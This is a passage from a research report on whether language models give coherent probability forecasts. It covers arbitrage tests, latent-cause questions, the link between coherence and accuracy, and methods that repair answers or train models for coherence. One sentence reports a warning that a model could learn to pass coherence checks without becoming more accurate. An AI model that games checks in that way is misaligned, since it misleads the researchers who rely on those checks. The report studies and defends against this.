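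A multiple-choice question avoids this problem because its probabilities automatically add up to 1, but they may disagree with the yes/no answers. For the same category, the two formats differed by 0.09 on average for Jev and by 0.13 for Qwen's token probabilities. Rescaling the yes/no probabilities to add up to 1 did not help Jev and only reduced Qwen's difference to 0.085. A researcher who asks a model which of three companies will lead in AI, and separately asks how likely each one is to lead, should therefore be wary of combining the two sets of answers.

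GPT-5.1 was also less coherent when there were more outcomes. When Yuan and colleagues asked separately for the probability of each of three or more outcomes, exactly one of which had to happen, the sum was typically off from 1 by 0.47. Some increase in error is expected because there are more forecasts to add. But averaging ten runs cut the squared error by only 21 percent. By the same calculation as before, noise made up less than a quarter of the squared error, so asking again would leave most of the inconsistency in place.

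*From Prompts to Posteriors* also used ForecastBench questions, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and two smaller models. It tested three rules, with ten sets of questions for each: the probabilities of all possible outcomes should add up to 1, a broader event should be at least as likely as a narrower one it includes, and two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability. When the questions were asked in separate sessions, almost every model broke almost every rule in more than half of the sets. Models broke the rules much less often when the questions were asked within one conversation. The study counted violations but didn't measure their size, so we can't tell how many were trivial.

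### Forecasts about share returns

*Dutch Books for Language Models* tests whole sets of forecasts at once. For each of 100 stock-date pairs, a model received the stock's last 60 daily returns, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, but not the stock's name. It then forecast the next day's return, which could fall below −1, between −1 and 0, between 0 and 1, or above 1. These four ranges can form 14 events, such as "below 0" or "not between 0 and 1". Three numbers determine all 14 probabilities, so a model's forecasts can contradict each other in many ways.

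The study collected 365,100 answers from 15 models, each answer in a separate session. Most of the answers (345,500) came from GPT-OSS-120B, which the researchers also used for all their follow-up experiments.

Average arbitrage profits ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Giving a probability of 0.70 to both an event and its opposite would produce a profit of 0.20, so Mistral's answers were badly incoherent. GPT-OSS-120B's average is equivalent to giving 0.502 to both. Even so, its profit was at least 0.001, far more than rounding could cause, for 48 of the 100 combinations, and at least 0.01 for six of them.

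GPT-OSS-120B, released in August 2025, scored as more coherent than newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so a more capable model is not always more coherent. The ranking may depend on the set-up, because each model ran with its provider's default reasoning setting and the study did not check whether the order would hold with other prompts.

#### Connecting two stocks

Incoherence increased when the questions connected two stocks. GPT-OSS-120B first answered the 14 questions about each stock. Combining the two sets of answers cannot reveal a new conflict, because any coherent forecasts for one stock are compatible with any coherent forecasts for the other. The model then gave joint forecasts for the 16 ways of pairing a range for one stock with a range for the other. Adding these joint forecasts raised the average profit by 0.0024 (95 percent interval 0.0020 to 0.0030), more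 than the model's score for a single stock.

To rule out the effect of having more questions, the study also compared the linked and dispersed sets described earlier. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.16 to a return below −1 for stock A. In a linked set, it also forecasts this event together with each of the four ranges for stock B. If it answers 0.03, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.03, the total is 0.18 instead of 0.16, and a bettor can exploit the difference. In a dispersed set, each joint question involves a different range for stock A. An answer of 0.06 only has to be compatible with the forecast for that range, so the same small errors would probably go unnoticed.

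Profits may be higher in the linked sets because each has one more equation that must hold exactly, which can expose errors that would not be detected in a dispersed set. The higher profits therefore do not necessarily mean that the model's judgments about connected events are worse.

#### Events years away

The study also tested forecasts of the return on a single day 2, 5 or 10 years ahead. GPT-OSS-120B's average profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, nearly four times its average for the next day. Distance alone may not explain the increase, because the profit did not grow between 2 and 10 years. The questions about distant days were also longer and included an instruction to assume that the stock would still be listed.

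### Questions with a hidden cause

*Latent Coherence* (October 2026) tests the law of total probability when the model has to work out part of the explanation. In one item, three news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. Careful sources are right 85 percent of the time and careless ones 55 percent, but the model has to infer which kind each source is. One of them, the Vigoum Gazette, reports that the plant will stay open. In separate sessions, the model estimates the probability that the plant will close, the probability that the Gazette is careful, and the probability that the plant will close if the Gazette is careful or careless. The correct answers fit together:

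0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

The study gave seven models the same 1,590 prompts. The table shows each model's mean residual (the average size of the gap in log-odds) and its persistent residual, which leaves out the noise from rewording.

| Model | Mean residual | Mean gap in percentage points | Persistent residual (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
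| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) |

Claude Haiku, Gemini and DeepSeek show substantial persistent incoherence, and GPT-6.1 Sol shows a small amount. DeepSeek was almost exactly coherent on most questions but consistently wrong on a few, which have a large influence because the persistent residual squares the errors. Claude Opus's answers changed with the wording, but the changes averaged out. Its interval extends to 0.14, so it may still have as much persistent incoherence as GPT-6.1 Sol.

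A fixed correction would not remove much of this incoherence. Claude Haiku's and DeepSeek's direct answers were higher than the implied ones on average, while Gemini's were lower, but in all three models the gaps varied widely around these averages from question to question.

The same models did well on simpler checks. For example, the probabilities they gave for the possible hidden causes usually added up to within 0.02 of 1.

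### Evidence in numbers and in words

Three types of question in *Latent Coherence* came in two versions. One version gave every probability as a number, and the other used phrases such as "usually". The types were:

- **Faults:** finding which of three faults a machine has from an inspection log, and forecasting whether it will fail.
- **Sources:** judging a claim from the reports of sources that may be careful or careless, as with the textile plant.
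- **Linked claims:** judging a claim that is true only if several statements are all true, based on reports from such sources. For instance, a company might have its offices in a certain building and also publish a certain author, whose books cover the Cold War.

The table gives the mean residuals for four of the models and the average for all seven.

| Question type | Evidence | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Claude Haiku 5.5 | All seven |
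|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults | Numbers | 0.000 | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Faults | Words | 0.044 | 0.055 | 0.075 | 0.110 | 0.106 |
| Sources | Numbers | 0.000 | 0.045 | 0.013 | 0.020 | 0.025 |
| Sources | Words | 0.152 | 0.176 | 0.261 | 0.382 | 0.230 |
| Linked claims | Numbers | 0.012 | 0.046 | 0.169 | 0.376 | 0.162 |
| Linked claims | Words | 0.164 | 0.230 | 0.641 | 0.798 | 0.421 |

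Verbal evidence did little harm in the questions about faults, and linked claims with numerical evidence were easy for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus. Linked claims with verbal evidence were much harder. For each of the seven models, their residual is larger than the sum of the residuals for faults with verbal evidence and linked claims with numerical evidence. The samples are small, though, with 40 checks for each version of the linked claims and five for each numerical version of the other types.

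One possible explanation is that a model interprets the words differently each time. If it takes "usually" to mean 70 percent in one session and 80 percent in another, its answers will conflict even if its reasoning in each session is sound. In six of the seven models, rewording the question did cause more noise when the evidence was verbal. But changing interpretations cannot fully explain the incoherence, because Gemini's persistent residual was 0.35 with verbal evidence and 0.09 with numerical evidence. Models can also be incoherent when the evidence is numerical. DeepSeek's persistent residual was higher on the numerical questions (0.36) than on the verbal ones (0.19), although the intervals overlap.

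### Forecasts after the condition comes true

A model that gives P(B|A) = 0.50 should also give B a probability of 0.50 after learning only that A has happened. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) calculates how much a bettor can gain when a model's present forecast differs from the average of the forecasts it will give after learning more. For a yes/no event and a difference of D, the largest certain loss is D/(1 + D) of the forecaster's starting wealth. In the running example, the model now gives B a probability of 0.20, but its forecast would average 0.255 if it followed its own conditionals after learning whether A happens. With that difference of 0.055, the certain loss could reach 5.2 percent of starting wealth.

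In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) tested how well 24 models update their forecasts. They paused eight games of FreeCiv, a strategy game in which civilisations compete, and let the computer play each one to the end of the test period 1,000 times, which gave them good estimates of the true conditional probabilities. Each model forecast an event, learned one true fact about the later game, and forecast the event again. Where the fact should have changed the probability by more than 0.05, the models moved in the right direction 86 to 94 percent of the time. However, they misjudged the size of the change so badly that, on average, the new forecasts were no more accurate than the old ones.

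This test measures accuracy, and a model can be coherent but wrong. The models also ran at the lowest available reasoning setting, so they may be capable of better. Still, the result is a reason for caution about using models as judges in a cross-impact study. A model may get the sign of an influence right but its size wrong, and a conditional probability depends on both.

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) trained classifiers to estimate probabilities from the internal states of 12 open models, rather than asking the models for them. The models processed factual statements, such as one that places the city of Surat in India, and conditional statements that began with "Given". At most 0.21 percent of the pairs tested were exactly coherent, under a version of the probability rules that allows statements to be neither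 true nor false. However, the typical correction needed to make them coherent was only 0.015 to 0.062 per probability, depending on the subject. Counting failures would therefore have made the models look much worse than measuring the size of the corrections did.

### What to expect on questions about AI

None of these tests used questions about how AI developments affect one another. The conditional questions in *Latent Coherence*, for example, were about invented plants, machines and publishers.

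Forecasts about AI in 2032 have several features that were associated with larger conflicts. The events are connected, most of the evidence is in words, and many of the probabilities are far from 0 and 1. The closest comparison is probably the linked claims with verbal evidence, where the mean residual was 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5. If a model directly gives a training limit a probability of 0.20, a residual of 0.16 means that its other answers imply about 0.18 or 0.23, depending on the direction, and a residual of 0.80 means that they imply about 0.10 or 0.36. The conflict in the running example, between 0.20 and 0.255, is well within this range.

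Conflicts among a model's forecasts about AI could also be larger or smaller than this. The prompts in *Latent Coherence* contained all the relevant evidence, whereas a model that forecasts AI policy relies partly on its training and may draw on different considerations in each session. But its training data may also include published forecasts of the same events, and repeating them could make its answers agree. The study also avoided extreme probabilities, so it is a poor guide to forecasts of rare catastrophes.

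The share-return scores are even harder to apply to the six-event test proposed earlier, because an arbitrage profit depends on the set of questions. For the 44 questions about two stocks, 15 numbers determine a coherent set of answers, which leaves 29 answers that could contradict the rest. The six-event test has 45 such answers, and most of its questions are conditional.

A direct test would be cheap. The 1,590 prompts in *Latent Coherence* cost about $4 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $18 with Claude Opus 5.5. If the prompts were of similar length, the 990 sessions of the six-event test would cost roughly $2.50 and $11, respectively.

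## Whether incoherent forecasts are inaccurate forecasts

When two of a model's answers contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong. In the running example, the model's direct estimate of the probability of a training limit (B) is 0.20, but its other answers imply 0.255. Whatever probability the evidence supports, the errors in these two figures add up to at least 0.055.

The actual errors may be far larger. If the evidence supported a probability of 0.70, the two figures would be too low by 0.50 and 0.445, and removing the conflict between them would barely reduce the errors. Perfectly coherent forecasts can be even less accurate. *Dutch Books for Language Models* gives the example of a forecaster who is certain that all share prices will rise by exactly 150 percent. No Dutch book exists against these forecasts, but almost any bet against them would win.

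The evidence that incoherent forecasters are usually less accurate is much stronger than the evidence that repairing their forecasts would make those forecasts more accurate. We cannot establish either claim by logic alone.

### The coherent set that always scores better

Suppose a model gives both an event and its opposite a probability of 0.60. One of the two will happen, so the squared errors will add up to 0.40² + 0.60² = 0.52. If the model had given both 0.50, the squared errors would have added up to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, so the coherent forecasts are more accurate whichever happens.

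De Finetti found that for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set has a lower total squared error in every complete scenario. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) proves the same for other continuous proper scoring rules, which give forecasters their best expected score when they state the probabilities they actually hold. No one can improve on a coherent set in this way, because any other set will do worse in at least one scenario.

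Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, replaces continuity with a weaker condition and proves that the new condition is as weak as possible. The requirement that the rule be proper matters. If the penalty were the size of the error instead of its square, forecasts of 0.60 for an event and 0.60 for its complement would receive a total penalty of 1.00, the same as forecasts of 0.50 and 0.50.

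With squared errors, replacing incoherent forecasts with the closest coherent set lowers the total penalty whichever scenario happens. We can treat a set of forecasts as a point, and each complete scenario as another point whose coordinates are all 1 or 0. The total penalty is the squared distance from the forecasts to the scenario that happens. The coherent sets fill a solid shape with the scenarios at its corners. Incoherent forecasts lie outside this shape, and moving them to the nearest point on it brings them closer to every corner. By Pythagoras' theorem, the penalty falls by at least the squared length of the move. In the example above, both forecasts move by 0.10, and the penalty falls by 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.02.

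The improvement applies to the total, so individual forecasts can get worse. Multiplying out the conditionals in the running example gives a probability of 0.15 for a limit with automated AI research and 0.105 for a limit without it. These should add up to P(B), which the model put at 0.20. The nearest coherent figures are 0.132, 0.087 and 0.218. If no limit comes into force, the changes affect the penalties as follows:

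| Forecast | Before | After | Penalty before | Penalty after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B with A | 0.150 | 0.132 | 0.0225 | 0.0173 |
| B without A | 0.105 | 0.087 | 0.0110 | 0.0075 |
| B | 0.200 | 0.218 | 0.0400 | 0.0477 |
| Total | | | 0.0735 | 0.0725 |

The total falls by 0.001, as it would in every other scenario. But someone who cared only about P(B) would have been better off with the original answer.

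The guaranteed improvement is also small, because it depends on the square of the correction. Even for the badly incoherent forecasts about the three AI companies, moving all six to the nearest coherent set guarantees an improvement of only 0.0034 in their average Brier score. If incoherent forecasters are much less accurate than coherent ones, most of the difference must come from something else.

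### Whether more coherent models are more accurate

Paleka and colleagues compared coherence with accuracy for models available in 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. They ran most of the models with and without instructions to reason step by step, and treated each version as a separate forecaster. To measure accuracy, they used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 questions that a model wrote from news articles. All had resolved by late August 2024. They built groups of related questions from each source and calculated how much each forecaster's answers violated the study's ten coherence conditions.

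The table gives the correlation between the logarithmic measure of violations and Brier scores. A positive correlation means that less coherent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Condition | Forecasting sites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Product rule, two events | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Product rule, three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Joint forecast within its limits | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Opposites add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
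| Same event in different words | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Law of total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten conditions combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

How closely forecasters followed the product rule, which links marginal, conditional and joint forecasts, was a good guide to their accuracy on both sets of questions. On the news questions, forecasters who broke the rule about opposites more were slightly more accurate, so that rule was not a good guide.

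These figures are imprecise because there were so few forecasters. With a dozen, for example, a correlation of 0.60 would have a 95 percent interval from 0.04 to 0.87, and a correlation of −0.36 would have one from −0.77 to 0.27. The two results for opposites could therefore reflect the same underlying relationship. The figure of 0.92 is the highest of 20 for this measure, one for each of the ten conditions on each of the two sets of questions. The highest of many uncertain estimates is usually too high. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not hold for later models.

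General ability could explain part of the relationship, because better models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate. For comparison, Paleka and colleagues correlated the models' Brier scores with their error rates on college-level questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The correlations were 0.55 for questions from forecasting sites and 0.38 for those from news articles. The ten conditions combined predicted Brier scores only slightly better than the MMLU error rates did, but the product rule predicted them much better.

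However, a capable model can still make incoherent forecasts. OpenAI's o1-mini was one of the best reasoning models of its time, but the probabilities it gave for an event and its opposite were inconsistent enough to count as a violation in more than half of the pairs.

The product rule may also have done well because it detects forecasters who stay close to 50 percent. Answering 0.50 to every question breaks only three of the ten conditions, including both versions of the product rule, and those three conditions had the highest correlations with accuracy on the news questions. If some models gave answers near 0.50 whenever they were unsure, the product rule may have detected a lack of information as well as incoherence. The pattern was less clear on the other set of questions, where one of the three had a correlation of only 0.20.

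*Dutch Books for Language Models* found a closer relationship among its 15 models. The rank correlation between arbitrage profits and Brier scores was 0.91, so both measures ranked the models in nearly the same order. Profits varied about a hundredfold, but Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 could be distinguished by their profits but only 32 by their Brier scores. For forecasts of the next day's share returns, which are mostly unpredictable, a coherence test may therefore need much less data than a comparison with outcomes to separate good forecasters from bad ones.

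Some of this correlation is built in, because the study calculated both measures from the same 14 forecasts. Mistral Small 3.2's arbitrage profit of 0.199 means that, on average, any coherent set of forecasts would differ from its answers by at least that much on at least one event. By the theorem, this adds at least 0.0028 to its average Brier score, which is about 15 percent of the gap between the best and worst models. The training data for some of the newer models may also have included the actual returns, and a model that had memorized them would be both more accurate and more coherent.

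### Whether incoherent answers are a warning within one model

Comparing answers from a single model removes differences in ability between models. *Latent Coherence* used questions with known correct probabilities and compared each residual with the error in the model's direct answer. Within each of the seven models, larger residuals went with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.62 for GPT-6.1 Sol. When Grok 4.7's residual was above 0.5, its direct answer was off by an average of 1.15 in log-odds, compared with 0.24 when the residual was at most 0.1.

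Arithmetic alone must produce a correlation of this kind, because a residual cannot exceed the sum of the errors in the direct and implied answers. If the two answers had independent errors drawn from the same normal distribution, the size of the residual would have a rank correlation of about 0.37 with the size of the direct answer's error. The correlation for Claude Haiku is hardly higher. Differences in question difficulty could account for much of the correlation above 0.37 in the other models, because a hard question makes every part of the calculation less reliable.

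The warning is still useful despite the arithmetic. Someone choosing which of a hundred forecasts to check by hand would do well to start with those that have the largest residuals, whatever the cause.

A small residual is much less informative than a large one. GPT-6.1 Sol had an average residual of 0.08 but an average error of 0.34. Even among the 94 answers with residuals of at most 0.1, its average error was 0.25, or about six percentage points for a probability near 0.50. Some of this error comes from questions that used words such as "usually", which stood for specific numbers that the model could not know. The same will happen with AI policy, where two careful readers may attach different numbers to the same evidence.

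### More coherent but less accurate

More coherent probabilities can be less accurate. In the study by Matta and colleagues, stated confidence in factual answers followed the product rule more closely than counts of repeated answers did, because it was nearly always close to 1. On 1,500 difficult factual questions, however, the typical gap between stated confidence and the actual share of correct answers was 0.78, compared with 0.25 for the counts. Stated confidence was higher for a correct answer than for an incorrect one about 56 percent of the time, little better than chance, compared with about 83 percent for the counts.

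A change to a model can also improve its calibration while making it less coherent. Matta and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 70B with a version trained further on human preferences. The further training reduced the calibration error from 0.365 to 0.325 but increased violations of the product rule by 15 percent. By contrast, telling a smaller Llama model to think step by step reduced its calibration error by 22 percent and its violations by 41 percent.

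Matta and colleagues conclude that "coherence and correctness do not scale together". Their evidence is that, among Llama models of different sizes, agreement between paraphrases changed with size but calibration did not. This evidence is weak because they describe larger models as more consistent in one part of the paper and less consistent in another. The comparisons also used only 200 questions per task, none of them about the future. But the results for stated confidence do show that a researcher who picks the most coherent set of answers may pick the least accurate one.

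### Weighting people by their coherence

Karvetski, Olson, Mandel and colleagues (2013) used the correlation between coherence and accuracy to improve human forecasts. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, they asked people for extra probabilities about related events, used these to correct incoherence in each person's forecasts, and gave more weight to people whose original forecasts were more coherent. In two studies, this improved accuracy by up to 30 percent compared with a simple average.

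Suppose one person gives a probability of 0.30 that there will be a training limit and 0.68 that there won't, while another gives 0.60 to both. The nearest coherent forecasts for a limit are 0.31 and 0.50, which average 0.405. If the first person's forecast gets four times the weight of the second's, the combined forecast is 0.348.

Karvetski and colleagues also found the method useful with people who say 50 percent to mean that they do not know. Extra questions about combinations of events can reveal this habit, much as the product rule may have exposed uninformative models.

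Weighting forecasters by coherence works if coherence predicts accuracy, whatever the reason. The more coherent people may have known more or taken more care. A research team could also give more weight to the more coherent of several language models, after checking that none of them is coherent only because its answers are extreme or uninformative. But making a single model's answers coherent will improve them only if the incoherence itself is causing some of the errors.

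### What happens when researchers repair the answers

Paleka and colleagues tested this with ArbitrageForecaster, a system built on GPT-4o-mini. Given a question, it generates a related one, such as its opposite or a paraphrase, and gets forecasts for both from GPT-4o-mini. It then treats the two forecasts as market prices, finds the coherent prices a trader would move them to for the largest guaranteed profit, and returns the new price for the original question.

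If two descriptions of one event receive probabilities of 0.70 and 0.40, for instance, the trader moves both to 0.555 and makes a profit of 0.095 whether or not the event occurs. This profit equals the improvement in the two forecasts' combined logarithmic score, so the repair is an application of the theorem with a logarithmic penalty.

ArbitrageForecaster became more coherent on the conditions that Paleka and colleagues used to repair it, and repeating the repair made it more so. The improvement was largest for opposites and smallest for the law of total probability. The forecasts were still not fully coherent. For example, if three successive paraphrases receive 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70, repairing each one against the next gives about 0.55 for the first and 0.65 for the second, although paraphrases should receive the same probability. Paleka and colleagues found no reliable improvement in accuracy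 or in coherence on other conditions.

This does not contradict the theorem, because the system keeps only one of the forecasts it repairs. In the example of 0.70 and 0.40, suppose the event happens. Moving both forecasts to 0.555 makes the first worse and improves the second by more. If 0.70 answered the original question and 0.40 answered a paraphrase that the system has now discarded, the user receives a worse forecast than before.

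Figures from Yuan and colleagues show the same effect on a larger scale. GPT-5.1 had a Brier score of 0.152 on their ForecastBench questions but 0.176 on the opposites of those questions, which another model had written. One could repair each pair by averaging the model's direct forecast with the one implied by its forecast for the opposite. The Brier score of such an average is the mean of the two scores minus a quarter of the mean squared gap between the forecasts. The mean squared gap was 0.047, so the result would be about 0.164 − 0.012 = 0.152. This is much better than the score on the opposites, as the theorem requires, but no better than the score on the original questions, which are the ones users wanted answered. The repair would also require twice as many forecasts.

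Yuan and colleagues tried a fuller version of this repair, similar to the least-squares methods in cross-impact analysis. They moved the forecasts to the nearest set that satisfied all the rules for opposites, sets of outcomes and nested events. This removed all the measured violations and improved the Brier score on the original questions by 2.8 percent. They also gave GPT-5.1 its own forecasts and a list of the rules, and told it to reconcile the forecasts. The revised forecasts followed every rule but had a Brier score 4.0 percent worse than the originals. The theorem guarantees that a more accurate coherent set exists, but a model can easily lose accuracy by producing a different coherent set.

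*Latent Coherence* provides another test, because each direct answer can be replaced with the one implied by the model's other answers. The implied answer was closer to the truth in only 39 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the model. Using it throughout would have reduced the average error of three models, by at most 0.07 in log-odds, and increased that of the other four. The theorem does not cover this repair either, because the repair changes one forecast by the whole gap instead of changing all of them slightly. In the running example, raising P(B) from 0.20 to 0.255 would reduce the penalty from 0.64 to 0.56 if a limit comes into force, but would raise it from 0.040 to 0.065 if one does not.

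Neither the direct nor the implied answer was more accurate for every model. Where Gemini 3.8 Flash's residual was above 0.5, the implied answer was closer to the truth 64 percent of the time. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the implied answer was closer only 28 percent of the time. DeepSeek V4-Pro's implied answers were poor mainly because its probabilities for the hidden causes were wrong. Researchers could find such patterns for a particular model by testing it on questions with known answers, but a pattern found with questions about invented textile plants may not hold for questions about treaties.

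Averaging ten answers to the same question improved GPT-5.1's Brier score by 6.6 percent and also made its forecasts more coherent. Averaging reduces random variation, which makes answers both inaccurate and inconsistent with each other. This variation may be another reason why the two faults occur together. Averaging also seems an easy first step for anyone who finds a conflict in a model's forecasts.

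### Training for accuracy

If accuracy and coherence have common causes, training a model to forecast more accurately might also make it more coherent. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. They used news articles to generate about 52,000 questions with short answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister, and added 2,000 yes/no questions from Metaculus. They then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rewarding both correct answers and well-judged probabilities. Rewarding only correct answers had made the model so overconfident that it would have scored better by reporting zero confidence in every answer.

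On 302 later questions, the trained model had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model. Chandak and colleagues also tested it on the long-range questions from Paleka and colleagues, which resolve by 2028. On these, its average coherence violation by the logarithmic measure fell from 0.031 before training to 0.026 after, although the training had not rewarded coherence.

| Condition | Before training | After training | Change |
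|---|---|---|---|
| Joint forecast within its limits | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% |
| Same event in different words | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% |
| Law of total probability | 0.041 | 0.034 | −18% |
| Product rule, two events | 0.039 | 0.033 | −15% |
| Product rule, three events | 0.036 | 0.035 | −3% |
| Opposites add up to 1 | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% |
| All ten conditions combined | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% |

The improvement was 15 percent by this measure and 4 percent by the frequentist one. The main text of the paper gives 44 and 19 percent, but the detailed results support the smaller figures. Coherence between an event and its opposite became considerably worse. The training questions mostly asked for a best guess and its probability, which may have given the model little practice with questions about something not happening. Coherence improved only modestly on the conditions that involve conditional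 forecasts, which matter most for cross-impact studies.

### Training for coherence

Yuan and colleagues trained a model to make forecasts both accurate and coherent. For each ForecastBench question, their system collects GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning for a group of about seven related questions. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reads the whole group and produces a new forecast for each question. Its training penalised squared forecasting errors, incoherence and large departures from the original forecasts. On questions published after its training data ended, the Brier score improved from 0.152 to 0.138.

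They then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. In the table, "violations" means breaches of the rules for opposites and for sets of outcomes. Negative changes are improvements over GPT-5.1's original forecasts.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |
| No penalty for incoherence | −9.7% | −52% |
| Ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% |
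| No access to GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| Average of ten runs, without training | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest coherent set, without training | −2.8% | −100% |

The penalty for incoherence made the forecasts much more coherent but had no detectable effect on accuracy, as measured by Brier score (p = 0.70). Replacing the related questions with repeated runs of the same question also made no clear difference to accuracy (p = 0.78). Most of the gain came from the written reasoning. Without it, the gain fell to 2.7 percent, about the same as for the simple repair.

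The reasoning probably helps because, unlike the numbers alone, it contains evidence about which forecast to change. Yuan and colleagues give an invented example in which a system gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1 percent and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5 percent. These forecasts contradict each other, and the nearest coherent answer is 0.45 for both. If the first forecast was based on the candidate's chances of being nominated and the second on opinion polls, a model that reads both explanations can combine the evidence and produce a better pair of forecasts.

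Andrews summarises several other studies that trained models for coherence. Betz and Richardson made a model more coherent by training it on its own output, using artificial data. Kim and colleagues reduced the gap between a model's current forecast and the average of its later ones. Qiu and colleagues trained models to imitate the predictions of a system that applies Bayes' rule correctly, and the models also improved on new tasks. Their training examples supplied correct inferences as well as consistent numbers, so the improvement may not be due to coherence alone.

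LawZero's proposed Scientist AI would also combine the two aims. *Latent Coherence* describes a system that would learn to estimate the probability supported by the data and be penalized for assigning inconsistent probabilities to possible explanations. It could answer a question directly or by averaging over explanations. With current models, averaging would often make the answer less accurate, as the comparison of direct and implied answers showed.

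Developers could apply a penalty for incoherence even to questions about AI in 2032. Andrews recommends such penalties as a supplement to other training signals, because a model can avoid them while making terrible forecasts. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to do well on coherence checks without becoming more accurate. They suggest training a second model to find the checks that the first is most likely to fail. This would make the checks harder to pass by following a few simple rules, but it would not teach either model anything about whether governments will agree to limit training runs.

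## Whether incoherence shows faulty reasoning

When a model's forecasts conflict, a natural explanation is faulty reasoning. A forecaster who read every answer from a single probability distribution over all the complete scenarios would give coherent answers. A model that gives incoherent answers therefore either has no such distribution or reasons badly from it.

This argument relies on two assumptions that can be false: that sound reasoning from a single picture always produces coherent answers, and that a model's output probabilities match its internal ones.

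### Limits on calculation

A forecaster may have a coherent view of the events but be unable to calculate exact probabilities from it, because 30 yes/no events can combine in more than a billion ways.

Checking answers for conflicts can be just as hard. Suppose a forecaster is certain of several hundred statements of the form "A happens, or B does not, or C does". These forecasts are coherent only if some scenario makes every statement true. Deciding whether such a scenario exists is the 3-SAT problem, and no known method solves every case in polynomial time (a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size). Anyone who gives informative answers to enough connected questions will probably be incoherent somewhere.

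This excuses few of the failures researchers have measured. Finding the conflict over P(B) in the running example takes two multiplications and an addition, and all 14 events in the share-return test depend on four ranges.

### Sound beliefs with noisy answers

Forecasters may also estimate probabilities from a limited number of imagined cases. In *Surprisingly Rational*, Costello and Watts (2012) propose that people follow probability theory but with random noise. In their model, the noise cancels out in some combinations of judgements, and for these combinations, people's answers in two experiments were very close to what probability theory requires. In other combinations, the noise produces systematic errors, which Costello and Watts use to explain four known biases, including the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge "A and B" to be more likely than A alone.

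Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, give the noise a purpose. Imagine a forecaster who simulates the future N times and sees an event happen in M of the simulations. The simple estimate M/N is often too extreme when N is small. With four simulations, for example, an event with a probability of 0.10 gets an estimate of zero about two-thirds of the time. The forecaster can improve accuracy by moving each estimate towards 0.5:

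(M + β) / (N + 2β)

where β sets the strength of the pull. The improvement comes at the cost of coherence.

Take the repaired forecasts for automated AI research (A) and a binding limit on training runs (B) as the underlying beliefs. With N = 10 and β = 1, the average answers would be:

| Event | Underlying probability | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.300 | 0.333 |
| B | 0.200 | 0.250 |
| A and B | 0.122 | 0.185 |
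| B without A | 0.078 | 0.148 |
| A or B | 0.378 | 0.398 |

The pull scales every answer down and then adds β/(N + 2β), or 0.083. These additions cancel when both sides of an equation have the same number of terms, as in P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B), where both sides come to 0.583. In P(A) + P(B without A) = P(A or B), the left side has one more term than the right, so it comes out 0.083 too high.

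Individual answers would also vary, with a standard deviation of about 0.11 for B, so a conflict like the one between 0.20 and 0.255 could easily arise by chance. Averaging many answers would remove this variation but not the pull towards 0.5. Incoherence that persists after averaging can therefore still come from coherent underlying beliefs.

If the sampling account is right, the answers for an event and its opposite should add up to 1 on average, because the pull raises one by as much as it lowers the other. The answers for three or more outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, should add up to more than 1.

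The results described earlier only partly fit a pull towards 0.5. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, most of GPT-5.1's error on opposites was noise, while most of its error on three or more outcomes was not. This pattern is expected if the totals for three or more outcomes were too high, but the reported error sizes do not show whether they were. In the study by Li and colleagues, Jev's answers for three categories added up to more than 1, but its answers for opposites conflicted far more than noise could explain. Qwen's token probabilities for the three categories added up to less than 1, which a pull towards 0.5 cannot produce.

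### Human-like errors in earlier models

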